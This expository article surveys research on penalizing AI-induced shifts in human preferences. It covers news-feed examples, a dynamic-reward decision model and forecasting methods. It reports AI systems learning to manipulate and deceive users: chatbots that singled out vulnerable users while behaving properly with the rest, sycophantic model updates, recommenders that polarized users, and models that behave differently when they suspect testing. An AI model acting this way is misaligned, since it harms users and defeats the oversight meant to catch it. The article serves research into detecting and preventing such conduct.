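# Penalizing AI-induced shifts in human preferences as a safeguard against manipulation

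## Preferences, influence and manipulation

A shift penalty is a term in an AI system's training objective that lowers the system's score when it changes what people want in ways nobody approved. Researchers have proposed such penalties, along with several related methods, because systems that deal with people every day can alter their tastes, opinions and habits, and a system trained for clicks or approval may score better by doing so. Most of the technical work concerns recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or news stories each user sees. Nearly all tests of the penalties so far have used simulated users.

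### A news feed as an example

Suppose a reader installs a news app because she wants dry reporting, such as budget votes, court rulings and trade figures. Each time she opens the app, it shows her ten headlines. Most suit her, but one or two are sensational, such as a murder trial or a celebrity feud. She opens one of these now and then, and the app shows her a few more. Six months later, the budget votes have almost vanished and she doesn't miss them. If a friend asked what she likes to read, she would now say murder trials.

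The app's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions, which here means choosing the next ten headlines based on everything the reader has seen and clicked so far. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. For a commercial feed, it usually measures *engagement*, such as clicks or minutes spent. The simpler way to train a feed is to consider only the next click. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, and it can be used to increase the total reward over many steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward this long-run training, with YouTube and Meta among the companies that have worked on it.

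A policy that maximizes clicks over six months can gain from showing a reader a headline she won't click today, if seeing it makes her easier to please later. Nobody at the company has to plan this. The difference between finding stories she likes and getting her to like the stories the app has matters to her, but the engagement total can be the same either way.

People's tastes drift anyway, so some of her change might have happened with any app or with none. Measuring the system's influence requires a *baseline*, a course of preferences to compare hers with. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she sees the same mixed page of headlines in January and in June, and her share of sensational picks rises from 10% to 60%, while the share among similar readers whose app picked headlines at random in between rises from 10% to 25%. The *induced shift*, the part of her change that would not have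 happened under the baseline, is then 50 − 15 = 35 percentage points. Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender in this way, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and call the changes that occur under it *natural shifts*.

The news reader is in what media researchers call a "reinforcing spiral". People choose content partly from existing interests, the content changes those interests, and the changed interests influence the next choice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to AI assistants, where a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. Such spirals don't always escalate, since friends, work and the rest of life also influence people. But they do make repeated clicking weak evidence that a preference existed beforehand. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how often real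 feeds produce harmful shifts, so the news reader is best taken as an illustration of a mechanism and not as a typical user.

### Beliefs, preferences and behaviour

This reader may have changed in several ways. She may now believe that violent crime is rising in her town, which is a change of belief, about what is true. She may want suspense from the news where she used to want information, which is a change of preference, about what she wants or how she ranks outcomes. And she clicks on different headlines, which is a change of behaviour. Any of these can change without the others. If the app puts murder trials at the top of the screen, she will probably click on them more even though her tastes are the same. If she hears that a new tax will hit her street, she will read more budget stories because of what she now believes, while her underlying wants, such as not losing money, stay the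 same.

Experimenters can measure belief and behaviour fairly directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question for at least five exchanges with a language model that had a covert goal, while a control group read information cards. Everyone then rated their view again and received two requests to act on it, one for a commitment in principle and one for money.

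Preferences are harder to measure because nobody observes them directly. Drawing on a long review of psychology and economics, Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that preferences also come in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These can conflict at the same moment. The reader might prefer murder trials at eleven at night, even though that preference doesn't fit the kind of citizen she means to be. Asking her doesn't fully settle what she prefers, because the question shapes the answer. In a classic experiment they cite, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, though the odds were identical. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) recommends that researchers stop inferring preferences or values from behaviour,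 and that they follow people over time because a single measurement cannot reveal drift.

Much of the technical literature nonetheless combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into one hidden variable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formally models decisions in which the person's evaluation of outcomes can itself change. It calls this variable the person's "cognitive state" and includes in it anything inside a person that affects how they judge an outcome.

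An algorithm that infers what people value has only their choices and ratings to go on, and these reflect everything that influenced them. It infers that someone who clicks on a misleading headline likes misleading headlines, and that a dieter who eats a donut prefers donuts. It may infer that a weak chess player who blunders wants to lose. Existing methods cannot reliably separate these influences, so calling their output "preferences" would claim too much.

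Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer not to count it as a preference shift when someone changes her mind on learning a fact, or turns down breakfast because she has just eaten, since she has not obviously changed what she values. They expect that modelers will often have to count such cases anyway, for lack of a better method. The earlier work on recommender systems has a related weakness, which its authors admit. It treats a preference as a hidden quantity that explains momentary choices, and this fits long-term wants poorly.

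If a penalty uses a measure that mixes beliefs with desires, a system that corrects a reader's false belief about crime can receive the same penalty as one that gives her a craving for crime stories. Designers who want to treat the two cases differently have to build in the distinction themselves, which requires deciding which beliefs are correct.

### What makes influence manipulative

Influence differs from manipulation, and definitions of manipulation vary considerably. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger reviewed definitions from several fields and found four central elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

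A system has an *incentive* to change a person if the change would raise its reward. The news app has one if people who love murder trials click more than people who love budget votes. *Intent* is harder to apply, since few people want to attribute purposes to a ranking algorithm. The usual solution is to judge from the system's behavior whether it acts as if it were pursuing the change rather than causing it by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes a similar approach. It treats influence as intentional if the system has an incentive to control something and does influence it, regardless of how the system works internally. *Covertness* means that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. *Harm* means that she ends up worse off.

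People disagree about whether manipulation requires all four. The definition that Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger propose requires incentive, intent and covertness but not harm, so a system that secretly steered its users toward eating vegetables could count as manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. In their account, it always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's deliberation. It may also do "outcome harm", which requires that the attempt succeed and that its success be bad for the person. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, because Article 5 forbids subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

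The four-element account suits the news feed better than definitions that require a malicious person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, which covers people who use AI against others, and treats risks to human autonomy separately as a systemic problem. The news app falls somewhere between these categories. Nobody at the company wants to harm the reader, but the policy may act as though changing her were one of its goals. Questions about incentive and intent still make sense when asked about the policy rather than the company.

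### Why a preference shift is only a proxy

A good teacher can take a pupil who hates poetry and, by the end of the year, have him reading it for pleasure. The teacher intended this large and lasting change, but it is hardly manipulation, because the pupil knew what the lessons were for and could argue back. Similarly, a smoker might ask a therapy chatbot to help her lose her craving for cigarettes, and succeed. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health bodies shape preferences deliberately and regard this as part of their duty. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason people use tutoring and therapy software.

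Manipulation can also leave preferences unchanged. Suppose a shop's sales assistant program displays a countdown beside an offer that never expires, and a customer hurries to buy a coat. The next morning he has less money, but his taste in coats is the same. Or suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the polling station has closed when it will stay open for another two hours, so she goes home. A neighbour later corrects her false belief, but by then the election is over. A comparison of her political preferences in the week before and the week after would show no change.

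A shift penalty therefore measures a proxy for manipulation, and the proxy errs in both directions. With no teaching as the baseline, the penalty is large for the teacher's legitimate influence but zero for the manipulative countdown.

How serious this is depends on how closely shifts and manipulation are correlated in practice, and there is little evidence on that. In the Google DeepMind studies, the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of manipulative cues in its messages did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a changed belief can come from a sound argument as easily as from a trick. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief shift as a measurable short-term effect of manipulation, following experiments by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives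 moved users' beliefs during ordinary advice conversations. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenters know the hidden incentive is there, but the operator of a live feed sees the shift without knowing what produced it. Researchers also cannot ethically cause lasting harm in such experiments, so the results provide little evidence about durable changes in what people want, which are the main concern of a shift penalty.

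The proxy is attractive because a computer can calculate it. Covertness and intent are difficult to quantify, while the distance between two forecasts of a person's preferences is already a number that training can use. Carroll and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no list of acceptable shifts will be complete, so a penalty on all other shifts will sometimes fall on harmless policies. That may well be tolerable for a news feed, which would lose some engagement, but it looks much worse for a tutoring program.

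The proposed remedies fall into three groups. Designers can penalize the shift by subtracting from the system's score when a user's forecast preferences move away from the baseline. They can also remove the incentive, as Farquhar and colleagues propose for any "delicate state", meaning a part of the world, such as political belief, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. This involves training the system so that it gets no reward through changing that state. The third option is to forbid every shift until someone with the standing to approve it has done so.

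Researchers devised these methods for systems that serve one user at a time, but the same question arises for an enforcer, a hypothetical and very capable AI system that has authority over everyone but only a narrow task. One example is the peacekeeping superintelligence proposed in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. Such a system could keep the peace more easily if people lost their taste for political quarrels. Could a shift penalty, or a related method, stop it from causing that change?

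## Why a system can gain by changing what people want

A system can gain by changing what people want when its reward depends on their later judgments and its actions affect those judgments. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning does not account for this, because it assumes that what counts as a good outcome never changes.

### A decision problem in which the person can change

In the standard model, the *Markov decision process*, the system takes an action a in state s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the value of that step, and the system is trained to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A fixed reward function suits a chess program because the value of a checkmate doesn't change over time. But a news feed's reward has to come from the reader, and she may rate the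 same headline differently a few months later.

The *dynamic-reward model*, or DR-MDP, which Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the person part of the problem. It has five components:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as which stories are available today.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each parameter θ stands for one cognitive state the person could be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as showing one headline or another.
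- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint transition function. It gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after the system takes action a.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward for a step as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it. Each θ has its own reward function.

The transition function is "joint" because one action can change both the world and the person. For example, showing a reader a headline can take up a minute of her morning and also make her slightly more interested in murder trials. If Θ contains only one θ, the person's preferences cannot change, and the model reduces to the standard one.

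The model does not settle whose judgment should count. If the reader's tastes change in March, a designer could score June's headlines by her January tastes, by her June tastes or by some other rule. Engagement training makes this choice by default. A click comes from the reader as she is at that moment, so a feed that maximizes total clicks maximizes

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

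H is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards, and Carroll and colleagues call the sum *real-time reward*. Each step's reward is evaluated using the θ at that step, which the system's earlier actions helped produce. The problem remains if θ is treated as a fact about the world and a single reward function depends on it, because the most natural reading of that function scores each step by the person's current cognitive state, which gives the same sum.

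### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in the 2024 paper has one person, Bob, with two possible cognitive states. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step if the system shows them, and returns to his original outlook if it does nothing.

Bob originally rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he rates exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. (The figures for being left alone come from a companion example in the appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.) If the system influences him at every step, the first step scores −100 and each later step scores 100. Over three steps, influencing him gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Over ten steps, the totals are −100 +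 9 × 100 = 800 and 10 × 10 = 100.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Influence him at every step, as he rates it at the time | The same influence, as original Bob would rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Over a horizon of H steps, influencing Bob yields 100(H − 2) and not influencing him yields 10H, so influence yields more once the horizon exceeds two steps. Delay doesn't help the system, since each step of waiting gains 10 and gives up 100. Original Bob's verdict, in the last column, affects only the first step of training, because the converted Bob supplies the ratings after that.

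These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If original Bob rated the first exposure at −10,000, influencing him would not produce a higher total until the 113th step, though a person who opens an app daily gets there in under four months. A critic might say that if Bob hates the idea of being converted, his objection should grow with the horizon, so that influence never produces a higher total. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two would escalate without end. The dispute rests on the assumption that a point of satisfaction from Bob in January can be added to a point from Bob in June, which philosophers and economists have long contested. Measuring total engagement relies on the same assumption, because it counts every click equally.

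In another of their examples, the assumption favors influencing a person who prefers to be left alone both before and after being influenced. Beforehand, the person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Afterwards, the ratings are 25 and 20. Leaving the person alone for three steps gives a total of 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced person rates everything higher. A news app would be in the same position if compulsive readers clicked more on whatever it showed them, even if they didn't want the app to encourage the habit either before or after they developed it.

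An example in the appendix uses the same numbers as Bob's but concerns Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand but welcomes it once she has some energy. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed, but the reward for influence is the same in both cases.

### When influence pays in general

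Theorem 1 in the same paper extends the result beyond Bob to finite problems with two cognitive states, natural (N) and influenced (I). The person starts in N, and the results of actions are not random. The person moves to I only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state of the world that the system can reach. Once in I, the person cannot return to N.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step under a policy π, starting with the world in state s and the person in cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s* its state just after the influence action. The theorem requires some policy π for which

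r̄(π, s*, I) − max r̄(σ, s₀, N) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies σ that never influence the person. If this holds, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person.

If the influenced person would give a higher average reward in the long run than the system could ever get from the person as they were, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by influencing them. The proof is that the system loses a fixed amount of reward by reaching and taking the influence action, while the advantage afterwards grows by at least ε per step on average and eventually exceeds that loss. For Bob, the first exposure loses 110 compared with leaving him alone (−100 instead of 10), and each later step gains 90, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because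 he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the sums above lead directly to the same conclusion.

The theorem's conditions simplify human behavior. Real people have more than two cognitive states, they respond unpredictably, and many of their changes wear off. The theorem also applies only when the horizon is "sufficiently long", which could mean a few steps or millions. It describes only one way an incentive to influence people can arise, since clickbait can increase a system's reward even at a horizon of one step.

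A larger gap is that the theorem concerns the best possible policy, and training may never find it.

### An incentive, a learned strategy and a side effect

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives useful terms for this gap. An incentive is *present* if it exists at all. It is *revealed* to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour it rewards more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Bob's example and Theorem 1 show only that an incentive is present. A feed could have one for years without acting on it. Its training data might be too limited to connect a headline in January with extra clicks in June, or better predictions might be an easier way to raise the score.

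A system can also change people when it has nothing to gain by doing so. Suppose training rewards a feed only for making its choices as random as possible. Readers might still become fonder of crime as a side effect, because crime stories are common and the feed shows a lot of them. Carroll and colleagues use "incentive for influence" for any case where every best policy changes the person, even by accident. The term *control incentive* is narrower and requires that changing the person be a means to a higher score.

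Designers can test whether a system's influence on preferences is a learned strategy or a side effect by removing the reward it gains from that influence and keeping the rest of training the same. With further training, a learned strategy should fade, while a side effect should persist.

### Experiments with trained systems

Krueger and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison, using problems kept small so that any strategy would be easy to spot. In the simplest, a program predicts two random numbers at every step and loses points according to its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. The experimenters left a loophole. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Exploiting the loophole adds about 0.25 (0.5²) to the squared error at first, then removes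 the other number's entire variance from the error at the next step.

Programs trained by gradient descent alone, which adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, made the intended predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a tuning method that runs many programs side by side, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The programs then often exploited the loophole, even though the definition of an error had not changed. The method ranked programs by their error at the end of each period, when those that had used the loophole had an easier task, so it tended to copy them.

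In a second problem, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned more immediately but less at the next step. The experimenters counted only the immediate reward in training, so they expected the agent to defect. Some agents learned to cooperate anyway, including some trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Cooperating in this game means giving up reward now to arrange better conditions later, as a system does when it converts Bob.

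The third environment was a simulated news service whose score depended on predicting users' clicks. A recommender can raise that score by making users' tastes more predictable. It can also drive away users who are hard to predict, for example by showing inflammatory stories that put off moderates. The audience's average taste then changes even if no individual's does, so a change in the average doesn't show that anyone's taste changed. Krueger and colleagues built drifting users into the simulation, so the relevant evidence is the difference in drift between training methods. Recommenders with population-based training caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests, and at the same level of performance they changed the user base more.

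Ordinary industry practice may reveal incentives in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that chooses one video at a time but ranks videos by predicted watch time for the whole session. Each choice looks short-sighted, but if the company keeps retraining the recommender on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, the recommender should approach the policy that maximizes watch time over the session.

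Kasirzadeh and Evans studied political news in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). They used Q-learning to train a simple recommender on simulated users whose political leanings could shift with what they read. It consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, then succeeded more reliably with later ones that catered to their polarized views. This is closer to the Bob example than the number-guessing task, since the system accepts lower reward early on to gain more from the users it has changed. But Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that polarized readers are easier to please, and real readers may not be.

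Experiments with language models are more realistic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots reliably learned to win approval through manipulation or deception. In a therapy setting, one encouraged a user to take methamphetamine, though the user was recovering from addiction. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest, so a spot check of conversations could easily have missed the problem. Extra safety training, or using a second model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

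These chatbots had clearly learned a strategy, since they treated vulnerable users differently from others in a way that raised their reward. But they learned to get approval, which a chatbot can do without changing what anyone wants.

### Evidence from systems in use

The clearest evidence from real products concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because of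 those other changes, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it is what one would expect from the simulations.

Flattery can also change the people who receive it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the answers that had these effects. However, the experiments measured short-term judgments and intentions, and the chatbots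 were not learning from the participants.

So a sceptic can fairly say that nobody has shown a deployed system shifting its users' lasting preferences on purpose. Qiu and Mei's recent review of advertising in AI products, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), supports this. They sort commercial influence into four tiers: mentioning a product, framing information, redirecting what a user does, and shaping preferences over the long term. As of May 2026, they found that the major assistants that carried advertising mostly kept it visibly separate from their answers, and they describe the evidence on less visible kinds of influence as "fragmentary feasibility demonstrations".

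However, the mechanism does not require a system to change people's wants on purpose. Population-based training copies the learners that score well, so if they scored well by changing their surroundings, that habit spreads. Training a feed could work the same way. Part of the objection still stands, because it is still unknown whether the training of any real feed or chatbot has found and kept a strategy that works by changing users' wants.

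There are good reasons why recommenders might not have learned to change what users want. Carroll and colleagues note that these systems work from rough estimates of long-term value, that users and content keep changing, and that platforms often rearrange recommendations for variety. These obstacles could weaken a strategy that takes months to work, though in 2024 nobody had measured by how much. If they have held systems back, better learning methods and longer records of each user would reduce them, and the incentive would remain. If people's lasting preferences are instead hard to change through a screen, more capable systems may make little difference. The simulations cannot distinguish between these explanations, because their designers chose how easily the simulated users change.

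The lack of reported cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Qiu and Mei review research in which users often failed to notice advertisements placed in a chatbot's answers, and could find those answers at least as helpful as ones without ads, so complaints and ratings would do little to expose the influence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so tests before release may miss it too.

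A platform could get much better evidence by training two feeds on the same stories, one to maximize the next click and the other to maximize clicks over six months. It would assign users to the feeds at random, then show everyone the same neutral page at the end and compare their choices. If the second feed had shifted choices further toward the tastes that produce more clicks, the most likely explanation would be a learned strategy. If both feeds had shifted choices similarly, that would suggest a side effect, or an incentive that exists even when a feed is trained only for the next click. Outside researchers can rarely run such a test, because the platforms control the training and the users' records.

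## Forecasting how a new system would change preferences

If a company releases a new feed to learn how it changes readers' preferences, it will find out only after the changes have happened. In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues propose forecasting these changes before release. Their method learns from logs of past sessions how users' preferences respond to what they see, then simulates how the same users' preferences would change under the new feed. Earlier simulations of recommenders relied on rules for preference change that researchers wrote by hand, whereas this method learns the rules from data. The designer still has to supply a *choice model*, an assumed rule linking users' hidden preferences to their visible choices.

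### Inferring a preference from a click

For each step, the log contains the *slate*, meaning the list of items the user saw, and the item she chose. It doesn't contain her preferences. The method describes each item by a list of numbers, x, and her preferences at that moment by another list of the same length, u. The item's value to her is u·x, which means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding up the results. The choice model is the *conditional logit*, a standard formula in economics:

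P(x | s, u) = s(x) exp(β u·x) / Σ s(y) exp(β u·y)

Here s(x) is the share of slate s made up of items of type x, and the sum runs over every type of item y on the slate. β measures how closely choices follow preferences. She picks from the slate at random if β is 0, and almost always picks what she values most if β is very large.

Suppose the news reader sees eight dry headlines and two sensational ones. Suppose also that there are only two kinds of reader. A budget fan values dry stories at 1 and sensational ones at 0, and a crime fan does the opposite. With β = 1, a budget fan opens a sensational story with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2.72) = 0.084, and a crime fan does so with probability (0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) = 0.405.

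If there was a 20% chance that she was a crime fan, and she now opens a sensational story, Bayes' rule raises that chance to

(0.2 × 0.405) / (0.2 × 0.405 + 0.8 × 0.084) ≈ 55%.

The same click would raise the chance only to 28% on a page with eight sensational stories and two dry ones, because budget fans often open sensational stories there too. The designer's assumption about how consistently people choose, β, matters even more. With β = 3, one click on the original page would raise the chance from 20% to 94%.

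### Simulating the new system

The method trains a neural network that takes a user's past slates and choices in order and outputs a *belief*, a probability for each preference she might have at the next step. It uses a network because applying Bayes' rule after each click would require knowing how preferences change between clicks. The choice model then uses the belief to predict her choice from the next slate. If the network gives a 55% chance that the reader is a crime fan, and she sees the original page again, the predicted chance of a sensational click is 0.55 × 0.405 + 0.45 × 0.084, or about 26%.

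The log shows what each user opened, and training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to those choices. Nobody tells the network what users preferred, but it can still learn how preferences change, because this improves its predictions. If people who saw many murder trials last week open more of them this week, even from an identical page, a network that shifts its estimate of their preferences toward crime after such a week will predict their clicks better.

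A forecast for one user under a new policy then takes four steps:

1. The network reads her real history and outputs a belief about her next preferences.
2. The new policy chooses a slate based on that history.
3. The computer draws a choice at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the simulated slate and choice to her history and returns to the first step, until it reaches the chosen horizon.

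Averaging the results of many runs gives a forecast of her preferences at each future step. Doing this for every user shows how the whole audience's preferences would drift.

A forecast that starts from a user's current state leaves out how the existing recommender has already changed her. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One infers a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and the other simulates how she would have changed from that point under a different policy, such as a random recommender. This estimate is rougher because it recovers only her initial preferences and not the rest of her state of mind, such as what she expected the feed to show her.

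### A test with known answers

Real users' preferences are hidden, so nobody can check such a forecast against them directly. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and users most valued items that pointed the same way. The users began near 130°. After seeing each slate of items, they expected future slates to resemble it and tended to drift toward preferences that such slates would satisfy. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users' choices less random around 80° and 270°, so training a feed for engagement would reward moving people there.

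The logs contained 10,000 sessions of ten steps each. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of them and tested it on the other 2,500. In testing, the network predicted users' next preferences and choices about as well as exact inference, a calculation that uses the simulation's true rules for preference change and so sets the limit on how well any method could do.

It also did nearly as well with a moderately wrong choice model, in which β varied around the circle differently from the true β. Larger mistakes in the choice model worsened both the results and the predictions of clicks. Since a real company can observe clicks, it could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts them best.

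The researchers next forecast the effect of a policy that had not produced the logs, a random recommender that in this simulation showed the same evenly mixed slate every time. The average forecast for 1,000 simulated paths closely resembled what happened to 1,000 of the "real" simulated users. However, this policy was not very new to the network. In half of the logged sessions, the old policy had shown the same slate 80% of the time, so the slate appeared in at least 40% of all logged steps, and about one session in twenty (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) would have contained nothing else. The researchers designed the logs this way to represent a company whose past systems resembled the one it wanted to forecast.

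Their results for more aggressive policies are less reassuring. A policy trained by reinforcement learning purely for long-run engagement pushed users' preferences far from where they started. The researchers scored the items its users chose by the preferences those users would have had under the random recommender. The true total was −1.09, but the forecast was 2.05. For a policy trained with a penalty on such shifts, the true total was 4.57 and the forecast was 3.88. Results were similar for a second pair of policies, trained on the learned model of users. Without the penalty, the true total was −1.83 and the forecast was 1.48. With it, the true total was 4.43 and the forecast was 4.41.

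The forecasts correctly ranked both penalized policies above both unpenalized ones. They reversed the order of the two penalized policies, whose true totals were close. The two large errors were for the policies that changed users' preferences most, and they made those policies look safer than they were. A company that approved any system with a forecast above zero would have approved the two harmful ones.

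### Different preferences behind the same behavior

Since the logs don't record preferences, a company can test the method only by checking whether it predicts choices. This test can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices.

When two in ten headlines on a page are sensational, the crime fan opens a sensational story 40% of the time. Suppose another reader values both kinds of story equally, but the sensational ones have large photographs that make them 2.72 times as likely to catch her eye. The probability that she opens one is also (0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or 40%. We therefore can't tell from clicks on the same page, however many we collect, whether a reader prefers sensational stories or just notices them more.

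Changes over time raise the same difficulty. If the company enlarges the photographs and readers start opening more stories about murder trials, a method that assumes a fixed choice model may treat the whole increase as a change in taste. A shift penalty would then penalize the feed for an effect of the page design.

Experiments can rule out some of these explanations. The company could remove the photographs for a random half of its readers and see whether the extra clicks disappear. But no amount of behavior can rule out all of them. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many combinations of preferences and decision rules fit any given behavior. A person who wants budget news and chooses well acts the same as a person who hates budget news and always picks the opposite of what she wants. The logit formula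 has this property too, since reversing the signs of both u and β leaves every probability unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that favoring the simplest explanation is not enough to exclude ones that sound absurd, such as a person always picking the opposite of what she wants. To exclude those, we have to assume something about people, for example that they mostly choose what they like.

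Carroll and colleagues accept that they need an assumption about how users choose. They considered learning the choice model from the logs too, but concluded that the problem would be too hard without this assumption or a substitute. They also acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply identical choices. This caused no trouble in their experiments, where they restricted the network to beliefs with a few smooth peaks on the circle, and it recovered roughly the right ones. But the simulated users did choose by a logit formula, and the "wrong" choice model was wrong only about β. Real readers sometimes click by accident or open a story because a friend mentioned it. They can also close the app, while the simulated users had to choose something from every slate.

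A company could forecast clicks and penalize changes in them without using a choice model, but it could not then treat changes caused by new tastes differently from changes caused by a new page layout. Making that distinction is the reason for estimating preferences.

### Gaps in the logs

Suppose the old feed never showed more than two sensational stories at once. Its logs then contain no evidence about how readers change after six months of seeing only sensational stories. The network will still produce a forecast for such a feed, but only by extending patterns from milder pages. Errors can also build up, because each simulated choice becomes part of the history used for the next prediction. A ten-step test is short compared with years of daily use.

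Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be more varied, since companies usually try many policies over time. They also expect that modeling real users will require far more data, and more varied data, than modeling their simulated ones, because people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect from a feed.

Researchers can fill ordinary gaps in the data with trials, such as showing some readers more sports for a month. Data on harmful influence are harder to collect, because researchers would have to manipulate people to get them. To learn how a lonely person changes when a chatbot encourages dependence, for example, they would have to give lonely people such a chatbot. They can do this only briefly and with mild versions, so they have the least evidence about the cases that are most important to forecast.

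Language models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If this leads a model to behave better with simulated users than with real ones, the forecast will be too favorable.

### Measuring change in real conversations

Experiments with people give some idea of how predictable such changes are. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after five to ten exchanges, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The researchers then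 gave four language models each transcript and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second.

The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions explained at most about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The root-mean-square error was 20 to 22 points. Participants' actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores made little difference.

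The models predicted averages more accurately than individual results. Across all participants, each model's average prediction differed from the actual average by less than three points, so a forecast might be useful for a large group even when it is poor for any one member.

This task was also easier than a designer's, because the models read the conversation that had changed the person's mind, while a designer forecasting before release has to predict the conversation too. Predictions tended to be best when the AI used a participant's profile to pursue a harmful aim and worst when it used the profile for a benign one. Shen and colleagues suggest that blatant persuasion is easier to recognize in a transcript. If so, forecasts will be least reliable when the influence is subtle.

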